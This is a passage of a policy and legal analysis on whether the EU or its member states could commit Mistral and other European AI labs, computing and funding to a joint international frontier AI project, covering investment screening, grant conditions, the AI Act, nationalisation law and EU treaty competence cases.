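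Microsoft has also agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, though it did not invest in the September round, according to Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Mistral needs such customers because its computing plans cost far more than it raised in that round. Mensch told the inquiry that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion over five years, and Mistral wants up to one gigawatt by 2030. The September round brought in roughly $3.5 billion, or 7% of the cost of a gigawatt. A government that took control of Mistral would therefore inherit data centres that paying customers were already using, and probably a lot of debt. Even if no customers were using it, a gigawatt would be only a fifth of the power that Belfield expects a frontier training run to need by 2030.

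### Other European developers

Domyn, a private Italian company formerly called iGenius, is building a large open model with EU computing time. The Italian government's main leverage over it is the "golden power" law, which lets the government veto foreign purchases in strategic sectors or attach conditions to them. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, Germany, makes image generators. American investors led its $300 million funding round in December 2025, but the German government would decide whether a foreign company could buy its German business.

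The American chip designer AMD bought Silo AI, a Helsinki lab, in 2024 for about $665 million. Silo AI had trained its open Poro and Viking language models on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. The public had paid for much of the computing, but this did not prevent the sale. The models remain free to download, but the researchers, who would have mattered more to a joint project, now work for AMD.

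### Buying shares and blocking buyers

A government that wants a say in a company can buy shares. France has an agency that does this in companies the state considers strategic, as its head told the Assemblée nationale. Half of Mistral would cost more than €10 billion at its latest valuation, and the founders or a large number of investors would have to agree to sell. The Union has no comparable agency. Its existing fund leaves decisions to EQT, but the Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. That fund would give the Union influence only if its rules let the Commission keep voting rights or vetoes.

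National governments can also block other buyers, which is cheaper. France screens foreign investment to protect public security, public order or national defence, as an official told the Assemblée nationale. A foreign takeover of a company working on sensitive technologies, including AI, needs the economy minister's approval. Investors from outside Europe normally need it to acquire 25% or more of the votes in an unlisted company. Raconteur reported in July that Samsung was expected to invest around €1 billion in Mistral. That would buy about 5% of the company, so the French government probably had no formal say over the investment.

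The EU's 2019 screening regulation lets the Commission give an opinion on a foreign purchase that may affect several member states or an EU-funded programme. The government concerned must consider the opinion and, if an EU-funded programme is at stake, explain any decision not to follow it. A revision agreed in December 2025 requires every member state to screen investments in sensitive fields, including AI, but the final decision stays with the country where the target company is based. The Commission can itself prohibit large mergers, but only to protect competition. If a large American technology company tried to buy Mistral, the Commission could therefore object to the buyer's market power, and the French government could object to the security risk.

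When screening a purchase, the minister can also approve it on condition that the buyer keeps research in France or continues to supply the government. But these conditions bind the buyer, and if nobody makes an offer, screening gives France no power to put Mistral into an international project.

### Conditions on grants and computing time

The EU and its member states can both attach conditions to the grants and computing time they fund. So far they have used these conditions to get more European models built, and have asked for little control over the results.

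In February 2026 the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one large European model. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The model needed the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Applications closed on 13 April. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, to build a model for all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026).

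The prize is small by frontier standards. Even 2.5% of all the AI compute that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele counted in Europe, public and private, would equal about 3,100 H100 chips. Those chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40% of peak speed, roughly twice the training compute of GPT-4. EuroHPC owns only part of Europe's chips, so EUROPA will probably get considerably less from EuroHPC's existing machines.

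The Commission expects the winner to make the model openly available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This condition prevents Domyn from keeping the model to itself, but it gives the Union no advantage over others, because a partner in a joint project could download the model without the Union's permission. The announced terms do not reserve ownership for the Union or oblige the consortium's researchers to work on anything else afterwards.

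SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is trying to create new companies instead. Its Next Frontier AI programme planned to fund up to ten teams from July 2026, with up to €25 million for each team over several stages and some teams eliminated after every stage. The programme would cost less than €250 million, because eliminated teams would not receive the full amount. According to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, up to three winners would remain in autumn 2028, and each would get help to raise as much as €1 billion for a frontier lab. Much of that money would have to come from other investors.

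SPRIND promises the teams freedom to pursue their own approach, and its pitch does not include a public stake in the labs. It generally lets teams in its competitions keep their intellectual property. So Germany could pay for the riskiest two years of a new lab and then have no more power over it than over any other German company. The programme is open to teams from across Europe, so a winner might be based in another member state, whose government would do the screening.

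Public funders could require the developer of a frontier model to license it to a joint project on fixed terms as a condition of a grant. This would go further than an ordinary Horizon Europe grant, which leaves the results with the organisation that produced them. Under such a grant, EU institutions get free access to the results for policy work, and the grant agreement can let the funder object to a transfer to a country outside the programme. A new lab that needs the money might accept a licensing condition, but Mistral can raise €3 billion privately and would probably decline unless the public contribution were very large.

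### Public purchasing and the AI Act

National and local authorities do most public buying, although EU law requires them to open large contracts to bidders from all member states. Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French public bodies about 10%. The main French contract with a published price is a framework agreement for Caisse des Dépôts and associated bodies, worth up to €140 million over four years, according to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026). That averages at most €35 million a year, and part of it goes to the two service companies that won the contract. Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, so it could afford to lose this customer.

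Like France, Luxembourg buys from Mistral on a large scale. In June 2025, its government announced a partnership with the company, partly to bring Mistral's AI into the state administration (*Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership*, 2025). Mensch told the inquiry that Luxembourg's central ministries use Mistral on a scale that France's do not. Large contracts like these could persuade Mistral to join a joint project that wanted to hire it, but a customer's usual sanction is to stop buying, which would not produce a model.

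The EU has the main regulatory power over Europe's AI labs. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models such as Mistral's. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €1 billion in revenue could be fined up to €30 million.

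These powers would help the Union enforce a joint project's safety rules on European companies but would not let it hand over their models. The Commission can get access to a model to check whether it complies with the Act, but it must protect the developer's trade secrets and can't pass them to a foreign laboratory. The Act also excludes AI made solely for military or national security purposes, and most of its duties for developers begin when a model goes on the market. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, the Union would need a new law to apply that limit to models that companies use only internally.

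### Compulsory acquisition and Article 345

A government can also take over a company without its owners' consent, and in the European Union only the member states have this power. Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union says that the EU treaties do not affect national rules on the system of property ownership, so each country decides whether a company or industry should be publicly or privately owned. EU law does not require France to keep Mistral private, and the treaties give the Union no power to nationalise it.

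The Union's Chips Act of 2023 comes closest to an exception. In a declared shortage, the Commission can order certain subsidised chip factories to fill crisis orders first. The factories' ownership doesn't change, and the Union has no similar power over AI labs.

Article 345 does not exempt governments from the rest of EU law. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled that France could not keep a special share that let the government veto large purchases of shares in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The veto restricted the free movement of capital, and its criteria were too vague for investors to predict how ministers would use it. The *Essent* case of 2013 concerned a Dutch law that kept energy networks publicly owned. The Court confirmed that a country may forbid private ownership but must still justify the resulting limits on investment. France could therefore nationalise Mistral, but a permanent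 veto over its shareholders would need precise rules and a good security reason. State aid rules would also apply if France overpaid the owners or subsidised the company afterwards.

The French Parliament would have to pass a law to nationalise Mistral. The Constitutional Council ruled in 1982 that owners must receive fair compensation in advance. At the latest valuation, compensation would cost about €21 billion, more than Horizon Europe spends in a year and a half. Once the state owned the shares, it could appoint new managers, who could sign an agreement with a joint project.

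Requisition would be faster. Since 2023, the French cabinet has been able to requisition people, goods and services to meet an actual or foreseeable threat that endangers the nation's essential activities or justifies carrying out France's international defence commitments. The owner is entitled to compensation. In a security crisis, the government might be able to use this power to take over Mistral's chips temporarily. Requisitioning them for a peacetime research partnership would be much harder to justify, and the courts could review the decision.

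### Could France deliver Mistral?

France has more influence over Mistral than any other government. It owns shares through Bpifrance, it can screen foreign buyers, and its armed forces are a customer, as Reuters has reported. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral has no legitimacy to tell the armed forces how they may use its products, and that a democratic government should set the limits. Given these views, he would probably listen carefully if the French president asked him to join an allied project.

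But Mistral has strong reasons to bargain. It earns only about 30% of its revenue in France, and Mensch says its mission is to remain independent. It has promised customers that they will control their own data and computing. A project that closed its models, or let Washington decide who could use them, would undermine what Mistral sells. When President Macron and the Dutch prime minister gathered eight large European companies in Paris in December 2026, Mistral and ASML pledged to develop computing capacity together. Both companies could expect to gain from this, so the pledge is weak evidence that Mistral would make a sacrifice at France's request.

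France could probably secure Mistral's buildings and chips by compulsion, but not its staff. Mistral had about 1,000 employees in May 2026, and its researchers could leave for American companies that pay far more. Nationalisation would give France the unpublished models and the training methods, but these lose value quickly if the people who understand them leave. It would not give France control of the models Mistral has already published for anyone to download.

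France could probably negotiate Mistral's participation and protect the company from a foreign takeover, but it could not commit Mistral without the company's consent. The Union could offer money, computing time and common rules, but it would need that consent too. A foreign government that wanted Mistral in a joint project should ask for the company's signature and for a promise from France to consider the project when screening any later change of owner.

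## What may the Union sign on its own?

The Union needs a basis in the treaties for every promise it makes, whereas France could make a promise about Mistral in its own name. Under the treaties, the Union can sign research agreements with other governments without any member state signing too, and only the Union can sign agreements on some rules for AI products. Neither power covers national research budgets, private laboratories or intelligence services, so the Union could sign alone for only part of what a joint project would need.

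### Parallel competence

In most fields that the Union and the member states share, both can make laws, but the member states may act only to the extent that the Union has not. This rule, which lawyers call pre-emption, is in Article 2 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the Union's two main treaties. Once the Union has harmonised the safety requirements for toys, for example, France can't keep different ones. The member states regain the power to act if the Union repeals its rules.

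In research, the Union and the member states have parallel competences. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Union run programmes for research, technological development and space, but its use of that competence "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs". However much the Union spends on AI through Horizon Europe, Germany can still fund the same research and sign an agreement on it with Japan.

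This makes it easier for the Union to join an AI project, because a Union research agreement doesn't take away governments' own powers. It also makes it harder for the Union to be the only European member. The Union can't use its research powers to keep France out of a rival project, or to stop Germany and the Netherlands from joining the same project as the Union. Forethought's draft treaty proposes both countries as founding members.

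The limits of research are less clear. The *Balance of competences review*, which the British business ministry (BIS) wrote while the UK was a member, reports uncertainty about the research competence and adds that the Union may only support the member states' work on innovation. Training and studying models in a laboratory counts as research on any reading of the term. If the laboratory also sold access to its models, the Union would probably need a second legal basis, such as its power to regulate the internal market.

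### The research articles

The Union has to take its decisions on research under the treaty's research title, and four articles there matter for a joint project.

Article 186 is the most direct legal basis. It allows the Union to cooperate with other countries and international organisations when carrying out its main research programme, currently Horizon Europe, and to sign agreements on the details. The Union's predecessor, the European Community, signed a general science agreement with the United States in 1997, and Canada joined part of Horizon Europe under an agreement signed with the Union in July 2024. No member state signed either agreement. The Union could use the same article to open its AI research to American laboratories or to pay for joint work with them. It could not commit research that member states fund themselves, because the article covers only "Union research".

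Under Article 185, the Union can join a research programme started by several member states, with their agreement, and take part in the bodies that run it. The European Parliament and the Council jointly decide whether to join. In 2017 the Union used this article to join PRIMA, a programme on water and food research around the Mediterranean. The Union offered up to €220 million, which the participating states had to match, and signed separate agreements under Article 186 to bring in countries such as Egypt and Morocco. An AI laboratory could grow in the same way, with a few member states founding it and the Union and non-EU countries joining later.

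Article 187 lets the Union set up joint undertakings, such as EuroHPC, "or any other structure" its research programmes need. Under Article 188 the Council adopts the founding regulation by qualified majority, after consulting Parliament and a committee of employers, trade unions and other groups. The Union could therefore create a joint undertaking for frontier AI even if several governments voted against it, though it could hardly make them contribute.

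Non-EU countries can be members of a joint undertaking, as Norway is of EuroHPC. But the Council can amend the founding regulation without their consent, and the Union's court has final authority to interpret it. Norway accepts these terms for supercomputing, but the United States would almost certainly want a treaty before it shared a frontier AI laboratory.

### When only the Union may sign

Article 216 allows the Union to sign an international agreement in four situations, which Niedźwiedź (2019) quotes in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*. The Union may sign if the treaties provide for the agreement, as Article 186 does for research; if it needs the agreement to achieve one of its objectives; if a binding Union law provides for the agreement; or if the agreement is likely to affect common EU rules.

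The main legal attraction of a single European signature is that an agreement the Union concludes also binds the member states under EU law, even if none of them has signed it. If Spain broke the terms of a joint AI project to which only the Union was a party, the foreign partners would complain to the Union, which would be responsible to them, and the Commission could take Spain to the EU's Court of Justice.

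Article 3(2) gives the Union exclusive competence, meaning that only the Union may sign, if a Union legislative act provides for the agreement, if the Union needs the agreement to exercise its internal powers, or if the agreement may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The third case, which comes from a dispute about lorry drivers, is the most important for AI.

In 1962 five of the six members of the European Economic Community signed a European agreement, known as ERTA or AETR, on the work of crews in international road transport. Too few countries ratified it, and negotiations reopened in 1967. In March 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on drivers' hours and rest periods. A year later the six governments agreed in the Council to finish the negotiations and join the agreement as individual states, and the Commission sued the Council.

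The Court of Justice (1971) ruled that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may no longer accept obligations towards other countries that affect those rules, whether they act "individually or even collectively". No treaty article mentioned transport agreements with other countries, but the Court held that the Community's power to make them followed from its transport regulation. The Commission still lost the case, because much of the negotiation had taken place before the regulation existed and the Court accepted that announcing a new division of powers so late might have put the outcome at risk. That exception was for a transitional period, so governments could not count on it today. But a late change in who negotiates could put AI talks at risk in the same way, and Europeans would do well to settle who signs before the talks begin.

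The Union rarely has exclusive competence over research agreements under this test. Horizon Europe's rules cover the Union's own grants but not what governments fund, so a French research agreement with Japan would leave those rules unchanged. Article 4(3) also keeps member states free to act on research even where the Union has acted. The main exception concerns the Union's own resources. Finland can't promise anyone the Union's half of the hours on LUMI-AI, because EU law governs who may use them.

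The AI Act is different because it applies to companies throughout the Union. Only the Union could sign a treaty that set other testing or documentation duties for models on the European market, because such a treaty would change the effect of the Act's rules. This would be true even if the treaty and the Act did not cover exactly the same subjects. In *European Commission v Council of European Union* (Court of Justice EU, 2014), the Court annulled a decision that let the Union and the member states negotiate a planned convention on broadcasters' rights together, because EU copyright law already covered most of the subject.

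### The AI convention

The Union has already claimed exclusive competence over one AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the Union, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eunews reported that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed the convention for the Union in Vilnius. All 27 member states belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed.

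According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent", so joining the convention may affect common EU rules. The Union therefore has exclusive competence under Article 3(2), and only the Union should become a party.

Some governments doubted that the Union alone had competence over the convention. When the Council voted on the signature in August 2024, 24 delegations were in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). Portugal declared that the competence was shared, particularly for matters the AI Act leaves out. It pointed out that the convention's exemption for national security is incomplete, because even exempt activities must respect international law and democratic processes. Italy voted to send the convention to Parliament,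 but it also saw reasons for a "concurrent competence" in a statement attached to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). One reason was that member states need their own laws to apply the AI Act fully.

Portugal's objection is the stronger of the two. The Council decision bars the Commission from speaking about national security in the convention's meetings, because that subject belongs to the member states. The Union, without its member states, has thus joined a treaty that puts a small duty on activities the Union has no power over. The duty is too general to cause much trouble here, but the same lack of power would be a serious problem in a treaty about a secret AI laboratory.

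Governments that accepted the Union as the convention's sole signatory for Europe's 27 member states still wanted it to have one vote for each of them in the conference where the parties will interpret the text and consider amendments. The Union will ask for those votes. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the Union. This would be lawful, since the Union can authorise member states to act even in a field of exclusive competence. France warned in 2024 that it would examine "all appropriate steps" if it got neither the votes nor the authorisation.

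The other countries have reason to refuse. If every current signatory ratified, the Union would have 57% of the votes, with 27 against one each for the other 20 parties. The conference must adopt its voting rules by consensus, so any of those 20 could object. The United States is one of them, and it would surely raise the same objection in a joint AI project.

The convention is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the Union had ratified. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of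 five. As long as the 27 member states stay out, the three Council of Europe ratifications must come from the organisation's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. The Union's claim to sign alone has therefore made it harder for the convention to take effect.

The convention is a weak precedent for pooling laboratories. It does not apply to defence, and it covers research and development only where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, as the Council of Europe explains. The governments also limited what they had conceded. Under the decision of April 2026, the Union and the member states will assess case by case who is competent for each future AI agreement.

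### From mandate to conclusion

Article 218 prescribes the same basic procedure for nearly all Union agreements:

1. The Commission recommends opening negotiations and the Council authorises them. It can add instructions, usually known as the mandate.
2. The Council names the negotiator. This is normally the Commission, but the Union's foreign policy chief takes over if the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy.
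3. When the text is ready, the Council authorises the signature. It can also decide to apply the agreement provisionally before ratification.
4. Parliament gives or refuses its consent. It can't amend the text.
5. The Council concludes the agreement, which is the Union's equivalent of ratification, and the Union notifies the other parties.

The article requires Parliament's consent only for certain agreements, including those that set up institutions for cooperation and those with important consequences for the Union's budget. A joint AI project would need consent on at least these two grounds.

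The Council normally decides by qualified majority at each stage, so one government can't stop the Union from signing. But it needs unanimity for some subjects, including most of foreign and security policy. Hungary or any other member state could therefore veto an agreement mainly about military AI, but not one mainly about research, so how the drafters describe the project would matter a great deal.

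National governments also follow the negotiator closely. The Council can appoint a committee of national officials that the negotiator must consult. When the Commission wanted to link the Union's carbon market with Australia's, member states asked for more involvement than the Commission had proposed, according to the judgment that Lexploria reproduces. The Court ruled in 2015 that the Council could require regular consultation but could not make the committee's detailed positions binding on the Commission. A negotiator on AI would have some room to bargain within a mandate that most governments had approved.

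Who may sign for the Union has also been disputed. In its statement on the August 2024 vote, the Commission cited a Court judgment from that April and insisted that arranging the signature is its prerogative, except in foreign and security policy. So a commissioner would probably sign a research agreement for the Union, although the Council would decide whether to sign.

The AI convention shows how long this takes when only the Union has to ratify. The Council authorised negotiations in November 2022. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) on signing followed in June 2024, and Jourová signed ten weeks later. Nine months after the signature, the Commission proposed concluding the convention. Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial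 Intelligence* (2026). The Council concluded it in April, and the Union ratified on 15 May. The process took three and a half years, including 20 months after the signature.

Nobody was in a hurry, since the convention required few changes to EU law. The parties to a joint project would have much stronger reasons to move quickly, and applying the agreement provisionally could avoid most of the delay after signature. There could also be a delay if any member state, the Commission, the Council or Parliament asks the Court whether the planned agreement is compatible with the treaties. If the Court says no, the agreement can't enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties.

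### When the member states have to sign too

An agreement must be mixed, meaning that both the Union and its member states sign it, if a substantial part of it is a matter for the member states alone. Niedźwiedź calls this obligatory mixity. In facultative mixity, the Union could legally sign by itself, but governments want to be parties as well. For AI, national security falls under obligatory mixity and research under facultative mixity.

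The law on facultative mixity was confused for most of 2017. In May the Court held in *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (Court of Justice EU, 2017), known as Opinion 2/15, that a planned trade agreement with Singapore fell within the Union's exclusive competence except for a few shared provisions. These included the rules on foreign investments that give the investor no control over a company, and the system for settling disputes between investors and governments. The Court added that the Union could not approve the shared provisions alone. On a literal reading, a single shared clause would force all the member states to ratify the agreement.

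In December the Court corrected that reading in *Germany v Council*, case C-600/14. The Union belongs to an international organisation for rail transport, and in 2014 the Council adopted a Union position on amendments to the organisation's rules. Some of the amendments concerned private contracts for carrying goods, on which the Union had no laws of its own. Germany, supported by France, argued that the Union therefore had no power to take a position on them.

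The Court disagreed. It held that the Union can have an external power without that power being exclusive, and that in a shared field it can act abroad without having legislated at home. Niedźwiedź explains that the Court also reinterpreted its opinion on Singapore, saying it had only noted there that the Council lacked the majority for the Union to act alone. Niedźwiedź concludes that an agreement in a shared field does not always have to be mixed, meaning signed by both the Union and its member states.

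A qualified majority in the Council can therefore decide whether the Union signs a research agreement alone. Niedźwiedź regrets that the judgment leaves unclear whether member states lose their own powers once the Union has acted. Germany had good reason to worry about this in transport, but it would have much less reason in research, where Article 4(3) lets member states keep using their powers after the Union acts. Some governments might still insist on signing too, for status or to control the details, and there might be enough of them to block the agreement.

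The Union can join a mixed agreement before every member state has ratified it. It signed the Istanbul Convention on violence against women in 2017, but the Council would not conclude it until all the member states agreed to be bound. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Opinion 1/19 Istanbul Convention* (2021) that the Council may wait for such a "common accord" but may not make it a condition. A qualified majority can end the discussion at any time and force a vote. Getting the Court's opinion alone took 27 months. The Union joined the convention in 2023, although several member states had still not ratified it.

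Opinion 1/19 prevents one government from holding up the Union's part of an agreement, but it does not speed up that government's own ratification, as the EU–Canada trade agreement shows. According to *Shaping EU trade policy post Lisbon*, the argument over Singapore also arose in the talks with Canada, and the Commission eventually agreed to treat the Canadian agreement as mixed. The signature was delayed in October 2016 because the Belgian region of Wallonia refused to let Belgium approve it. Most of the trade provisions have applied provisionally since September 2017. But all the member states must ratify the rules on investment protection, and in early 2025, more than eight years after the signature, ten of the 27 had not done so.

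A mixed agreement on AI would face the same delay, with worse results. Canada got most of what it wanted at once because the Union could lower tariffs on its own. In an AI project, the member states would contribute most of the money and all of the intelligence cooperation. If those contributions had to wait for 27 parliaments, the Union could provisionally apply only its own, smaller part. A training cluster might be obsolete before the last country ratified.

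The Union responded to the Singapore case by dividing the agreement. It concluded the trade part alone, and that part entered into force in 2019, while the investment part went to national parliaments. Negotiators could do the same for AI. One agreement would cover the Union's compute, research money and market rules, and willing governments could sign a second on security and national funding. The second agreement would not need all 27 member states, so a parliament that refused to ratify it would keep only its own country out.

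### What the Union could promise a joint project

The Union could promise its own computing time and the research money already in its budget without any member state's signature. EuroHPC's board would still have to admit the project, and a cautious partner would expect a clause that makes payments after 2027 depend on future budgets. Member states would have to sign for their own share of the computing time and money.

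The Union could sign an agreement on rules for AI products, and member states could not do so without its authorisation. This would apply if the project required safety tests before a model went on sale, or barred AI trade with countries that refused its limits. A founding group that left out the Union would have to ask for its help or drop those terms.

The Union could not promise Mistral's staff or unpublished models, and most of the work of keeping secrets would fall to national security services. The Union can protect classified documents it holds, and in 2007 it signed an agreement with the United States on exchanging such documents.

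Limits on large training runs, which both Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought propose, are the hardest to assign to either the Union or its member states. The Commission could argue that such limits would affect the AI Act, which already uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models count as posing systemic risks. The Court's broadcasting judgment would support this argument, because an agreement doesn't have to overlap completely with the Union's common rules to affect them. Governments could reply that the Act exempts military use, scientific research and most work on a model before its release, so a limit on exempt training would not affect the common rules.

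The Commission has the better case where a treaty covers civilian companies that intend to sell their models, but the governments are almost certainly right about their own military laboratories. The Union could remove much of the uncertainty about the cases in between by passing a law on large civilian training runs. Under the reasoning in ERTA, that law would give it exclusive competence over any treaty limit that affected the new rules. But a qualified majority of the governments would have to vote for the law, knowing that they would lose their own right to sign such limits.

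## What may the capitals sign or block on their own?

National governments already sign AI agreements with countries outside the Union, because the Union's research powers don't remove their own. The largest of these agreements could bring in more money than the whole gigafactory programme. Governments have less freedom once the Union is forming its own position on the same agreement, and they can't promise a partner exemptions from common EU rules. In a Union-level project, they could withhold secrets, vetted staff and some exports, but that doesn't stop the Union from making its own contribution.

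### France's campus with the United Arab Emirates

France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework for AI cooperation in Paris in February 2025. The French foreign and economy ministers signed for France, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, signed for the Emirates, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025). Nobody signed for the Union. The main aim was to attract investment in a one-gigawatt AI campus in France. The two presidents also committed to exploring purchases of advanced chips, training for specialists, and "virtual data embassies", which usually means servers abroad on which a country keeps data under its own law.

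The French presidency put investment in the campus at €30–50 billion, Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) reported. That is at least as much as the €30 billion planned for all seven gigafactories. France did not promise to pay this itself, and the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *UAE* (2025) attributes the investment to a consortium of French and Emirati "champions". France's role was mainly to provide a site, electricity and political support.

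Three months later, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, NVIDIA and MGX, an Emirati AI investment fund, formed a joint venture to build the campus, with a target of 1.4 gigawatts, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Akin's *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe's Largest AI Data* (2025) puts the reported investment at €8.5 billion, which probably covers only the early stages.

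The project has moved quickly since then. RTE (2026), France's grid operator, agreed in January to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. According to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline by the local authority, the builders got their main permits in July and August and started work in September, and the first three data centres are expected in early 2028. In June the partners announced a second site and a new goal of up to 3 gigawatts across France (Gulf Today, *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France*, 2026).

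If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the first 240 megawatts would run 120,000 chips. The full 1.4 gigawatts would run 700,000, more than the minimum of 600,000 for all seven gigafactories combined. So one member state, working with a foreign investor, may host more AI compute than the Union's main programme.

Hosting the chips would not give France the right to lend them to a joint project. The French state takes part in the campus through Bpifrance, one of four partners, and the computing time will go to customers. Mistral alone has secured up to 200 megawatts, which could take up most of the first stage. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament complained that the campus deepens France's dependence on foreigners, because most of the money comes from abroad and Nvidia supplies the most critical technology. The member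 also described Mistral as French only on paper, which is doubtful because its founders control the company. The point about chips is stronger, since Washington can restrict their export whatever Paris and Abu Dhabi have agreed.

### Germany's agreements with Canada

Germany has come closer to pooling a laboratory. In February 2026 its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a declaration of intent on secure compute, AI research and talent. They also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to coordinate with other trusted partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The declaration came ten weeks after the two countries announced their digital alliance. The Union took three and a half years over the AI convention, but a declaration of intent is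 much easier to sign because it creates few legal duties.

In September the two governments announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars, roughly €200 million, for LawZero (2026), a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI systems. It will open an office in Berlin and set up its dedicated computing in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, as Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Germany is helping to pay for a laboratory whose main machines will be outside the Union. No EU body had to approve Germany's choice of partner, though the sum is small compared with a frontier training budget.

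The governments have also announced support for Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). Wildberger described the approach as pooling the two countries' research and business capabilities.

The AI agreements are part of a wider partnership that Berlin and Ottawa intend to formalise by the end of 2026. The partnership includes defence, and *Stronger together* (Novak, 2026) describes Canada's plan to buy up to twelve submarines of a German-Norwegian design. Unlike the Union, Germany can offer a partner submarines, intelligence contacts and AI funding in one negotiation.

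Canada negotiates with the Union too. Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) sets out the "Alliance for the Future" that the two sides launched at a summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed around the same time that Canada was joining EuroHPC's supercomputer network. Solomon was in Berlin four days after the summit. Canada works with the Union on shared supercomputers and with Germany on laboratories and companies, and neither has prevented the other, which is how parallel competence should work.

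Germany could also let a joint project with Canada use some of its national computing time on the JUPITER supercomputer, subject to EuroHPC's rules on who may have access.

### Sweden and the duty to cooperate

The Treaty on European Union requires member states to help the Union carry out its tasks and to avoid anything that could jeopardise its objectives. Lawyers call this the duty of sincere cooperation. In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), the Court of Justice applied it to a government that had acted alone under a treaty to which the Union and all its member states belonged.

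The treaty was the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting pollutants worldwide. In March 2005 the Council recommended that Europeans consider proposing up to three more substances for the list, starting with those already controlled under a regional treaty, which did not include the industrial chemical PFOS. On 6 July national officials discussed further proposals in a Council working party but put off choosing the substances. Eight days later Sweden acted alone and proposed PFOS, and the Commission eventually sued Sweden.

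Sweden had a reasonable defence. The Council had not adopted a formal decision on PFOS, and a proposal did not change the law until the convention's members accepted it. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom intervened on Sweden's side. The British government warned that accepting the Commission's argument would in practice give the Union exclusive power in areas where the treaties did not.

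The Court ruled against Sweden. It held that the duty applies even when the Union and the member states share competence, and that a common position can take any form if there is enough evidence of its content. The Council's conclusions and the working party's minutes showed a common strategy not to propose PFOS yet, partly for economic reasons. Sweden had "dissociated itself from a concerted common strategy", which was likely to weaken Europe's negotiating power.

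The convention's voting rules made matters worse, because the Union could cast one vote for each of its member states in the convention, but only if none of them voted separately. If Sweden had voted for its own proposal, the Union would have lost its vote. The Union could also have been bound by a restriction it had not yet decided to seek. Van Zeben (2017) therefore summarises the breach as a departure from the common strategy that had consequences for the Union.

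Germany's funding of LawZero looks safe under this reasoning because it imposes nothing on the Union and did not undercut any known Union position. The French campus looks safe for the same reasons.

The legal position would be different if the Union and several member states were trying to join the same project. Suppose the Council had authorised the Commission to negotiate with Washington, and the Netherlands then opened separate talks about a founding seat. The Court treated such an authorisation as the start of joint European action in earlier cases against Luxembourg and Germany, which it cited in the Swedish judgment. From then on, member states owe the Union at least close cooperation, and may have to refrain from acting at all. The Dutch government would have to inform and consult the Commission, and would have a weak legal case if it offered Washington terms that the Council had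 decided to refuse.

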